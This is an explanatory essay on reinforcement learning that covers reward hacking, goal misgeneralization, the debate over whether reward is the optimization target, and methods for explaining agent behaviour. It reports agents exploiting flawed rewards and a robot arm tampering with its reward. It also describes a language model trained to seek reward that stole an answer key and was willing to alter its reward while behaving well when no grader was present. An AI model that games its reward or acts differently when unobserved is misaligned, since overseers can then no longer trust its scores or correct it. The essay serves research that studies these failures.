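A flawed reward may do no harm until an agent is good enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards, called proxies, for four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true reward, which stood for what the designers wanted. Their main experiments varied the size of the agents' neural networks.

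In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward was for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there, which can keep the average speed higher. Suppose ten cars on the highway slow from 20 to 17 m/s to let an eleventh in at the same speed. The average is then 17 m/s. If the eleventh car stops and the others continue at 20 m/s, the average is 18.2 m/s, but the people in the stopped car never reach their destination.

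The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour as the networks grew. The proxies looked reasonable, because in most cases runs that scored well on the proxy also scored well on the true reward, though the merging example was an exception. But in one version of Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks improved the true game score as well.

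The merging agent is hard to explain from its reward because the formula stayed the same while the behaviour reversed. "It merges smoothly because it is rewarded for fast traffic" would have been a fair explanation of the small network's behaviour, but it would have wrongly predicted what the large network did. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the change from behaviour, by comparing a policy's action probabilities with those of a policy that people had already approved. Each detector they reported did only slightly better than chance, or worse than chance, on at least one task.

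### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

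If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true one.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. Any improvement in the proxy then gains at least one room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner's total can't fall.

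The second proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 20 percent of the time. The proxy scores them 0.5 and 0.2, while the owner would score them 0.5 and 1.2.

The main theorem shows that, in general, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small shift in those frequencies raises one reward's sum and lowers the other's. The result still holds for the set of policies that score close to the best on the proxy. However, for a finite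 set of policies, such as those that never act at random, non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". The definition would count a dishwashing agent's reward as hackable because some policy that neglects the dishes would solve climate change.

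*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to ordinary use, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. The definition requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. A policy trained on the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. If the highway designers care about arriving undamaged, the car that finishes 13 percent of its 40-step drives is hacking by this definition, because people do far better.

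### Recent work on robots

Whether an agent finds a flaw can depend on chance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm earns reward for reaching a target. The researchers added a region where the arm could tamper with its reward, as if by holding down a button. The arm was very unlikely to discover this through random movements, but a standard algorithm consistently learned to do it once a target happened to lie inside the region.

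Robots increasingly train on rewards that are themselves learned from data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that such a reward can be accurate on its own data and still produce a poor policy, mainly because training takes the policy into situations the data did not represent well. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey, uses the phrase "largely undeveloped" for the question of how far a robot can train against a learned checker before the score stops reflecting how well it does the task. The existing evidence on the robustness of each reward model comes from its own developers. One possible defence, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is to train against a set of plausible proxies instead of a single one.

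Sometimes an agent exploits a flaw in its environment rather than in its reward formula. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour and separates agents that game a reward from agents that break the intended limits of their environment. Some of the Riverraid agents did the latter by using a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. Nobody could have predicted this behaviour from the reward without knowing about the bug.

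In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or no reward to gain from misbehaving. The model is much closer than the highway car to the "reward optimizer" that Turner's essay gave little reason to expect, but ordinary behavioural tests barely revealed this. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, which fits the pattern in the traffic experiments.

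### Is the reward to blame?

An agent can do something unwanted and earn reward for it even when its reward function favours the wanted behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a teaching program in which an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares to a goal worth 10 points. Two squares are pits, which normally carry a 10-point penalty and end the run. If a student changes the reward for a pit to +5, the agent enters pits, although the best policy is still to walk to the goal. With the program's discount factor of 0.95 and its small penalty for each step, the goal is worth about 6.4 from the start and the nearest pit about 4.0. The agent has explored too little to find the better option. If the reward for a pit is +20, the nearest pit is worth about 16.9, and the same behaviour is the best policy.

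Jueng can calculate the best policy because the grid is tiny. For larger tasks, Knox and colleagues suggest a rougher test. A developer takes a run with the bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns of the two runs. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If the corrected run scores higher, the agent is passing up reward, and the developer has to look for the cause in what the agent learned.

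## How can an agent trained on a sound reward learn a different goal?

An agent can learn to pursue something other than the rewarded goal, and so pass up reward, if the two always coincided during training. Pursuing either one earned the same return, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer the right one. The difference becomes visible only in a new situation where the two no longer coincide, and the agent uses the skills it learned to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. An explanation that quotes the reward formula then misdescribes the agent, even though the formula correctly states what the designers intended.

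### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else affects the score.

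The researchers trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

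Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right picks up some of them by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple program that picked at random between three ways of moving right. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. A developer who knew only the 59 percent figure might have concluded that the agent was trying to get coins and often failing.

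Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline did, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it further. The original agent had learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles from 100,000 layouts, but it could not learn from them that the coin mattered, because the coin's position never varied.

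### What the critic valued

CoinRun also shows how value estimates can mislead. Langosco and colleagues tested their agent's critic, which predicts the return, on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Next, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. But the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. If the policy had learned to seek the position with the highest estimate, the agent would have stopped there or come back.

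A developer could therefore explain the agent's run to the right in three ways. The specified reward suggests that its goal is to get the coin, and the critic suggests that its goal is to reach the wall. The test with the passable wall favours a simpler explanation, that the agent just moves right. The critic did show that the coin had little influence. Maps of which pixels affected the critic's estimate were less clear, since they highlighted the wall but sometimes also the coin.

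### Keys, chests and yellow gems

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to a reward as a goal. In another of the researchers' games, Keys and Chests, an agent earns reward only by opening chests, which uses up one key each time. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach the on-screen pictures of keys that show what the player is carrying.

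Sometimes the training situations don't determine which generalization is right. In one experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. That is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to follow shape rather than colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such choices with objects of different colours and shapes, and includes agents trained first on one object and then on another.

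### A wrong goal or a missing skill?

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that separates a wrong goal from a lack of skill. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new situation,

- it has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal,
- its behaviour doesn't fit that goal, and
- its behaviour does fit some other goal.

By one definition, an agent is capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with much less training than learning it from scratch would take. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

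One example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that other researchers had built to learn from a companion. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from run to run. It gains reward for visiting the right next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a companion bot often showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, avoided the obstacles easily, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong.

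When the researchers turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This failure of skill lowered its score less, because an agent that does nothing useful scores near zero, while one that capably follows a bad guide keeps losing points.

Langosco and colleagues propose a mathematical test for the same distinction. It compares two accounts of a run. In the first, an agent is heading for some goal, and in the second, a "device" follows a fixed rule that responds to what it observes. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and, on average over its runs,

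p_agent(run) > p_device(run)

where each term is the probability of the run under that account, averaged over many possible goals or rules. The researchers tried this on artificial runs in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Runs that headed for the goal's old position fitted the agent account far better. Runs that mostly wandered at random fitted the device account slightly better. For large environments the calculation becomes impractical. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out another gap, which is that the definition never specifies how low "low reward" has to be.

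Researchers don't always distinguish strictly between goal misgeneralization and a failure of skill. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent learns to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. The agent's policy is a decision tree, and reading the tree revealed that the agent had not learned the task in general. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a failure of skill.

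It is harder to distinguish a wrong goal from unfinished training. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. As it gets better at chopping, it usually clears the whole forest and earns almost nothing for a long time, until it learns to leave some trees. Shah and colleagues count the clearing as goal misgeneralization, because chopping faster had always earned more reward until then. Continued training corrected the behaviour because clearing the forest reduced the agent's reward. The CoinRun agent, however, could have trained forever on levels with the coin at the wall without its reward ever depending on which of the two goals it pursued.

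| Problem | During training | In a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | High return from unwanted behaviour | The unwanted behaviour may still earn a high return |
| Goal misgeneralization | High return from wanted behaviour | Low return, with skilful pursuit of something else |
| Failure of skill | High return from wanted behaviour | Low return, and the agent gets stuck or wanders |
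| Unfinished training | Return still below what more training would achieve | Usually a low return |

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner gives a general reason to expect a gap between reward and goal: reward only adjusts the network during training, or, in Turner's words, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers a training update. The robot's network is processing the rubbish, the bin and its arm movements at the time, so the update strengthens the connections between them. The network does not need to represent the button. If the robot later finds out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself, because its training has reinforced decisions about rubbish. Pressing the button would only train it to press buttons.

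Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, for example, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people care more about friends and food than about how many descendants they have.

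The CoinRun experiment supports only part of this argument. It shows that a reward can leave the agent's goal undetermined, but it doesn't test whether the agent would pursue the reward itself, because Langosco and colleagues never offered their agent a choice between the coin and the reward. Even an agent that chased coins everywhere would fit Turner's view, since a coin is an object in the game and the reward is a number in the training program.

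### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, an AI-alignment researcher, argued in the comments on the essay that reward and the intended task almost never match perfectly. An agent that understands its situation well enough will therefore get slightly more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which could almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater would like.

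Steve Byrnes answered that a slight advantage may not be enough. Training also includes other pressures, such as regularization, which penalises some kinds of network regardless of reward, and these may favour a policy that earns a little less. Experiments with small agents give this answer some support. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with the cheese at varying places near the top right corner, so going to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy. The agent still relied on the location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. But these agents had no understanding of how they were trained, so we can't infer from them what would happen with an agent that did.

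Other replies concern the type of agent. Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, but some agents plan. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns to predict several things, including the reward, and uses those predictions to search through possible moves. Jacob Cannell argued in the comments that a sensible agent of this kind would choose an unfamiliar option if it predicted a higher reward there.

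For such an agent, an explanation based on predicted reward describes part of how it chooses, but the prediction can still be wrong. A planning agent that had seen coins only beside the wall could learn to predict reward at the wall, and would then plan a route to the wall even when the coin was elsewhere.

The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, according to the online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Even a policy-gradient method can produce a policy that tracks reward, if the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. Suppose that only one of two levers gives a reward, and that the levers sometimes swap roles. A network without this input keeps pulling the old lever after a swap. A network that has trained through many swaps with its past rewards as input can learn to change levers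 after a few failures, without further training. But receiving past rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent will seek reward, since the agent that followed the bad guide also received them and did not use them to change course.

Turner has since become less confident that the original prediction holds for language models. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner writes that these models have already learned about reward from their training text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The reward seeker that Qi and colleagues trained in 2026 was willing to tamper with its reward, which makes the prediction look weaker for language models. A driving or robot policy that starts from a random network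 has no such knowledge of reward.

### Reducing the problem

The simplest remedy is to train in situations that separate the goals, as the randomly placed coins did. In another example, from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a game collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps behaved almost the same as those trained on the full 200. To use this remedy, though, designers must first think of the coincidence they need to break.

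Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, automate the search for such situations. They use regret, which measures how much return a policy misses in a given level:

regret = best possible return in the level − the policy's return

A mouse might be trained in 1,000 mazes, with the cheese in the top left corner in 990 of them and elsewhere in the other 10. The return in each maze is between 0 and 1. If the mouse always goes to the corner, its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best may well produce this behaviour. If the mouse later meets only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it can lose nearly all of the return.

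Minimax-regret training minimises regret on the worst possible mix of levels. For the corner-seeking mouse, that mix contains only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, and its regret there may be close to 1. The researchers proved that ordinary training can accept a policy with the wrong goal if the levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one are rare enough, though the proof doesn't establish how likely this is. They also proved that a policy within a small margin of the best minimax-regret score comes within the same margin of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

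In practice, a second program searches for levels with high regret and makes the agent train on them more often. In tests on three maze games, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until enough levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. That took about 10 percent of levels in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method tested worked at 1 percent. The most advanced method worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

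That version calculated the best possible return exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. The more practical versions estimate it from the best return the agent has ever achieved in the level. This estimate failed in Keys and Chests because an agent that has never done well in a level has low estimated regret there, so the program passes over the level the agent most needs to train on. One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training in that game. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in rare situations, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

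An agent that chooses its own targets can also go wrong by aiming for one it can't reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a component that estimates whether a target is feasible and can reject it if not. The paper argues that better estimates reduce both failures of skill and the pursuit of wrong goals, since judging whether a target is reachable also takes skill.

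More of the same training can't help if no training situation distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for two goals that have exactly the same best policies throughout training but differ sharply elsewhere. If a training method may return any capable agent with the best training behaviour, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal.

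An agent needs information from outside its original training to tell which of two goals the reward was meant for. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins, without any reward. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, then produced two guesses about what the original reward was for, reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. An agent that pursued both guesses, without anyone choosing, got it in 65.42 percent.

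## How are explanations built from what the agent does?

Anyone who watches the CoinRun agent on the new levels can see it run past the coin, which they could not learn from the reward formula. But most of what an agent does is uneventful. Fifty full drives by the highway car last more than half an hour, and a viewer may wait a long time for the few seconds that matter. A behaviour-based explanation therefore depends on a person or program choosing what to look at.

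### A short film of the agent

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, leave the choice to a program. It makes a short film from the moments at which the choice of action matters most, and it scores the importance of a state s by the gap between the agent's best and worst value estimates there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

On an empty highway, the car's five Q-values might range from 7.8 to 8.1, which gives an importance of 0.3. With another vehicle alongside, they might range from 1.2 for steering into it to 6.4 for slowing down. The importance is then 5.2, so the moment has a good chance of appearing in the film.

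The program runs the agent in simulation and keeps the moments with the highest scores. In tests on the video game Pac-Man, each film had five clips, chosen from 50 games. Each clip lasted 40 steps, with only ten after the important moment, so viewers could see what led up to it. Important moments included times when a ghost was very close, or when Pac-Man could eat a ghost or a power pellet, which makes ghosts edible for a while.

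The most important moments are often similar. Suppose a film of the highway car already has four near misses behind trucks, with importance scores between 5 and 6, and one merge with a score of 3. The basic program compares each new moment with the least important clip, so another near miss with a score of 5.5 would replace the merge. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new moment with the clip it most resembles, so the fifth near miss could only replace one of the other four, and the merge would stay.

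The scores come from the agent's own value estimates, so Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important. An agent with a wrong goal has the same problem. If the coin doesn't affect its estimates, as was apparently the case with the CoinRun critic, the coin won't raise the score of the moment when the agent runs past it, and the film could leave out the scene that would expose the mistake. The method also needs a Q-value for every action, which the usual PPO critic doesn't supply.

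The importance score has other weaknesses. It depends on the worst available action, even if the agent would never consider it. A car that could choose any steering angle would have a disastrous option at almost every moment, so nearly every moment would look important. Amir and Amir suggest measuring the spread of the Q-values instead, or combining the estimates of several agents. A film also doesn't show how common its scenes are, so viewers may give too much weight to a rare near miss. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability can look alike on film if they act alike in the most important states.

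### Asking for scenes

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose which clips of the agent to watch. They describe how a clip should start, how it should end and, optionally, what should happen in between, and the system searches a library of recorded runs for matches. The system needs no access to the agent's reward, value estimates or network.

In early trials, people typed requests in their own words, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log". These were often too vague for a program to search for. The finished system has drop-down menus of predicates chosen by an expert. For the highway, the predicates describe the car's lane and its position relative to other cars, and they combine into 30,000 possible requests.

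Suppose a user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle, stops being behind one at some point, and finishes in lane 4. The system turns the request into a formula in a version of LTL for runs that end:

(lane 1 and behind) and F(not behind) and FG(lane 4)

In a run that ends, FG(lane 4) means that the agent is in lane 4 at the last moment. The system reads a recording forwards until it reaches the end of a matching clip, then backwards to find where the clip starts. This takes time proportional to the length of the recording.

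Users can test their own guesses this way. For one experiment, the researchers built a faulty agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car on one side, and from then on tried to hit other cars. One participant suspected this trigger after watching two clips, and asked first for more clips of the same situation, then for clips with a car on that side but in any lane, then for clips in lane 2 alone. A HIGHLIGHTS film of the same agent might not have included the scenes needed to rule out the alternatives.

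The clips can still mislead, because the system returns only scenes that match the user's request. The same participant had earlier asked for clips that ended in a certain lane, to see whether the agent could get there or would crash on the way. The experimenter had to explain that every clip would show the agent succeeding. If a car crashes in nine out of ten attempts to reach lane 4, a user who asks for clips that end in lane 4 sees only the successful attempt.

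Users also wanted to ask about speed and distance, which the menus didn't include. An expert could add a predicate such as "less than 5 m behind", but it would only be true or false, and a clip that matches it wouldn't show how strongly the agent tends to follow closely.

### Behaviour as a number

Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour by such a tendency. They start from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described a smoker as someone who is likely to light a pipe in certain conditions, whether or not they are smoking now. From this they derive four properties of a behaviour:

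- It is action-based, meaning that it consists of actions the agent tends to choose.
- It is recurring, so it appears in many runs.
- It is graded, since a policy can show it strongly or weakly.
- It is scoped, because it concerns only some situations or some kinds of action.

One example is a music service that plays the same song in response to 10 percent of requests. Explaining any single choice wouldn't help, because there is nothing wrong with the song and only the repetition needs explaining.

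Formally, any function m from a policy to a number can serve as a behaviour measure. The measure for tailgating uses a fixed collection of observations in which the car is close to the vehicle ahead:

m(policy) = average of [1 − probability of SLOWER] over those observations

If the policy's probability of choosing SLOWER is 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 in three such observations, the measure is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6. This calculation needs only the policy's outputs, so nobody has to run the simulator. If the formula is smooth, a program can also calculate how the measure changes with each number in the network, which some of the methods below require.

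This measure of tailgating is crude because a policy that gives LEFT a probability of 0.9 whenever it gets close to a truck scores at least 0.9, even though changing lane is a good way to stop tailgating. A developer could avoid this by summing the probabilities of IDLE and FASTER instead.

The researchers built their collision measure from six scenes in recorded drives. The agent chose LEFT in two scenes, RIGHT in two and FASTER in two, and each choice led to a crash two steps later. The measure is the average probability that a policy gives to the action that led to the crash in each scene. Because it doesn't count crashes, a policy could score high but drive safely if it never gets into such positions, or score low but crash in other ways.

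Measures can also express the contrast implied by a "why" question. For "why brake rather than change lane?", the measure is the probability of SLOWER minus that of LEFT. In the first example, with the truck ahead, this is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Another kind of contrast compares the probability of the same action in two situations, such as braking with and without the truck ahead.

The definition is broader than the four properties. Expected return also assigns a number to every policy, so it counts as a behaviour measure, though few people would call "earning a lot of reward" a pattern of action. Whoever writes the measure has to make sure it describes a behaviour.

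### From a number to a reason

If a car has a high score for tailgating, a passenger can be told that "the car is close to the truck because it tends to follow closely". The passenger then knows that this occasion is typical, but not where the tendency comes from. Rachum and colleagues therefore treat the measure as the thing to be explained and look elsewhere for the explanation. They describe how three existing methods could explain a behaviour measure instead of the quantity each was designed to explain. They implemented none of the three, so there are no results by which to judge the idea.

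Data attribution would trace a behaviour to the experiences that trained it. The existing method, from *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), takes the single-step records that a PPO agent collects in one round of training and calculates which of them pushed the policy towards a particular action or a higher return. To apply it to tailgating, a developer would compare how each record pushes the network's weights with how the tailgating measure responds to those weights. In a network with only two weights, for example, the measure might rise by 2 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. A record that pushes the first up by 0.03 and the second down by 0.01 would then score 2 × 0.03 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.05, and the positive score means that it encouraged tailgating. If most of the high-scoring records came from steps on which the car closed in on a truck and collected the speed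 bonus, the developer would have a plausible origin for the habit. Reward would be part of that explanation, because the push from each record depends on the rewards that followed.

The scores cover only one round, although a change in the policy also affects what the agent experiences in later rounds. *RL-IF* (2026) tracked these longer effects in Lunar Lander and found that a record's influence changed when measured over more rounds. One-round scores tended to be too high for records from late in a run. The calculation also assumes a simpler rule for updating the network than most PPO programs use.

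Shapley values, which come from game theory, would divide a behaviour among the features the agent observes. The method that Rachum and colleagues start from, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), hides features from the policy and records how its performance changes. To hide a feature, it averages the policy's action probabilities over the situations that match the features still visible. Suppose that the tailgating measure has these values for a policy with two features:

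| What the policy observes | Tailgating measure |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.50 |
| Gap only | 0.30 |
| Relative speed only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.20 |

The gap lowers the measure by 0.20 when added first and by 0.25 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.225. The value for relative speed is −0.075. Together they account for the full drop of 0.30, with the gap contributing three times as much as relative speed to reducing the tailgating.

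The highway observation has 25 numbers, so an exact calculation would need about 34 million combinations like the four in the table. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that each combination involves an average over every possible state. Researchers have developed faster but somewhat less accurate approximations. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a version that divides the probability of one action in one state among the features. That probability is a simple measure of behaviour, so extending the method to a pattern of behaviour looks feasible.

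The inventors of the performance method objected to applying Shapley values to a policy's choices, arguing that people who ignore performance will draw wrong or incomplete conclusions about which features matter. This is a good reason not to use the tailgating values to judge whether the car makes good use of the gap, but a developer who only wants to know what the tendency to tailgate depends on isn't asking about performance.

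The third method would look for the smallest change to a policy that removes a behaviour. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) does this for a target return. The redirected version would search for a policy that minimises

|m(new policy) − target| + k × (difference between the new and old action probabilities)

The constant k sets how strongly the search avoids unnecessary changes. The researchers give a hypothetical example in which the collision measure falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The new policy brakes where the old one accelerated towards a nearby vehicle, and behaves almost the same everywhere else. The developer would still have to find this pattern by comparing the two policies, and another search might find a different change of the same size.

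Another risk of building a measure from six scenes is that a policy could reach the target by acting differently only in those scenes. The penalty on other changes favours this. A neural network would probably also change its behaviour in similar scenes, but the formula doesn't require it.

### Which states should count?

Any fault in the measure would affect all three redirected methods. Rachum and colleagues use overtaking to show how hard it is to choose the right observations. One policy might pull out when the truck is 20 metres ahead, and another when it is 10 metres ahead. Both overtake, but a measure based on the probability of LEFT at 20 metres would give the second policy a misleadingly low score.

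A policy may also never visit the chosen states. Training then does little to shape its actions there, so its action probabilities may be arbitrary. For example, a cautious car that always keeps 50 metres from the vehicle ahead might give FASTER a high probability in an observation taken 3 metres behind a truck, and the tailgating measure would then rate it as a tailgater. The problem gets worse when a developer compares hundreds of policies, since it is hard to find observations that all of them visit.

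Finally, to overtake, the car has to move left, speed up and move back at different times. A high probability for each action separately doesn't guarantee that the policy combines them to overtake.

The researchers think these problems can be solved and suggest methods from neighbouring fields. For the first, they point to learned representations that group situations by what they mean for behaviour, so that pulling out at 10 metres and at 20 metres would count as the same. For unvisited states, they suggest weighting each observation by an estimate of how often each policy would reach it, or calculating an upper limit on the measure's error. For sequences, they propose measuring the steps separately and joining them with temporal logic. Other programs can discover such steps automatically from recorded actions.

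Nobody has yet shown that these remedies work for behaviour measures. Weighting also loses an advantage of the original measure, which depends only on the policy's outputs. A weighted measure depends on where the policy's actions take it as well, and a developer has to estimate that. But weighting would stop the cautious car from being rated on a situation it never enters.

### Summaries written by language models

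Since 2025, researchers have also used large language models to describe behaviour in words. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 runs of an agent in a simple grid world and used a program with fixed rules to turn each observation and action into a sentence. They then gave the whole record to GPT-4 Turbo, which summarised the policy. Because its summaries varied, they generated ten and picked one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual. One agent, which could see only a small area around it, had to find a key and unlock a door. According to the summary, it moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned, following the right-hand wall.

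To check the summaries, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents, each about two minutes long, and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered an average of 81 percent of the students' points across the six agents tested, counting partial matches as half. The students accepted 82 percent of the model's points, scored the same way. All three students who assessed one agent rejected the model's statement that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

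Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than it seems. The students had watched two minutes of behaviour and the model had read 50 runs, so some of the points they rejected may have been true. They may also have accepted plausible statements that were false, since nobody tested them on the policies. Some participants in a separate user study liked the summaries because they seemed to give the agent's reasons. But the model had only a description of the task and a record of what happened, so any reasons it gave were interpretation.

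In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of a policy could be used to predict its behaviour. They trained three agents for Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. One agent earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another earned it for hoarding items, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. A language model answered 41 questions about particular situations, such as why an agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword. A second program used each answer to predict what the agent would do if the situation changed in five specified ways. The researchers made the changes, ran the policy and counted the correct predictions.

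| How the model produced its answer | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| From general knowledge | 14% | 0.99 |
| With explanation tools, including HIGHLIGHTS | 17% | 0.99 |
| With tools, then reviewing its own draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| With tools, then testing its claims on the policy | 46% | 0.97 |

In the last method, the model splits its draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. To test the claim that the agent makes a pickaxe because it wants iron, for instance, the model can remove the iron from the situation and run the policy again. If the agent still makes a pickaxe, the test refutes the claim, and the model leaves it out of the final answer. Rereading the draft without such tests barely helped. Two of the agents chose the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so an explanation based on how people usually play the game couldn't have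 been right for both.

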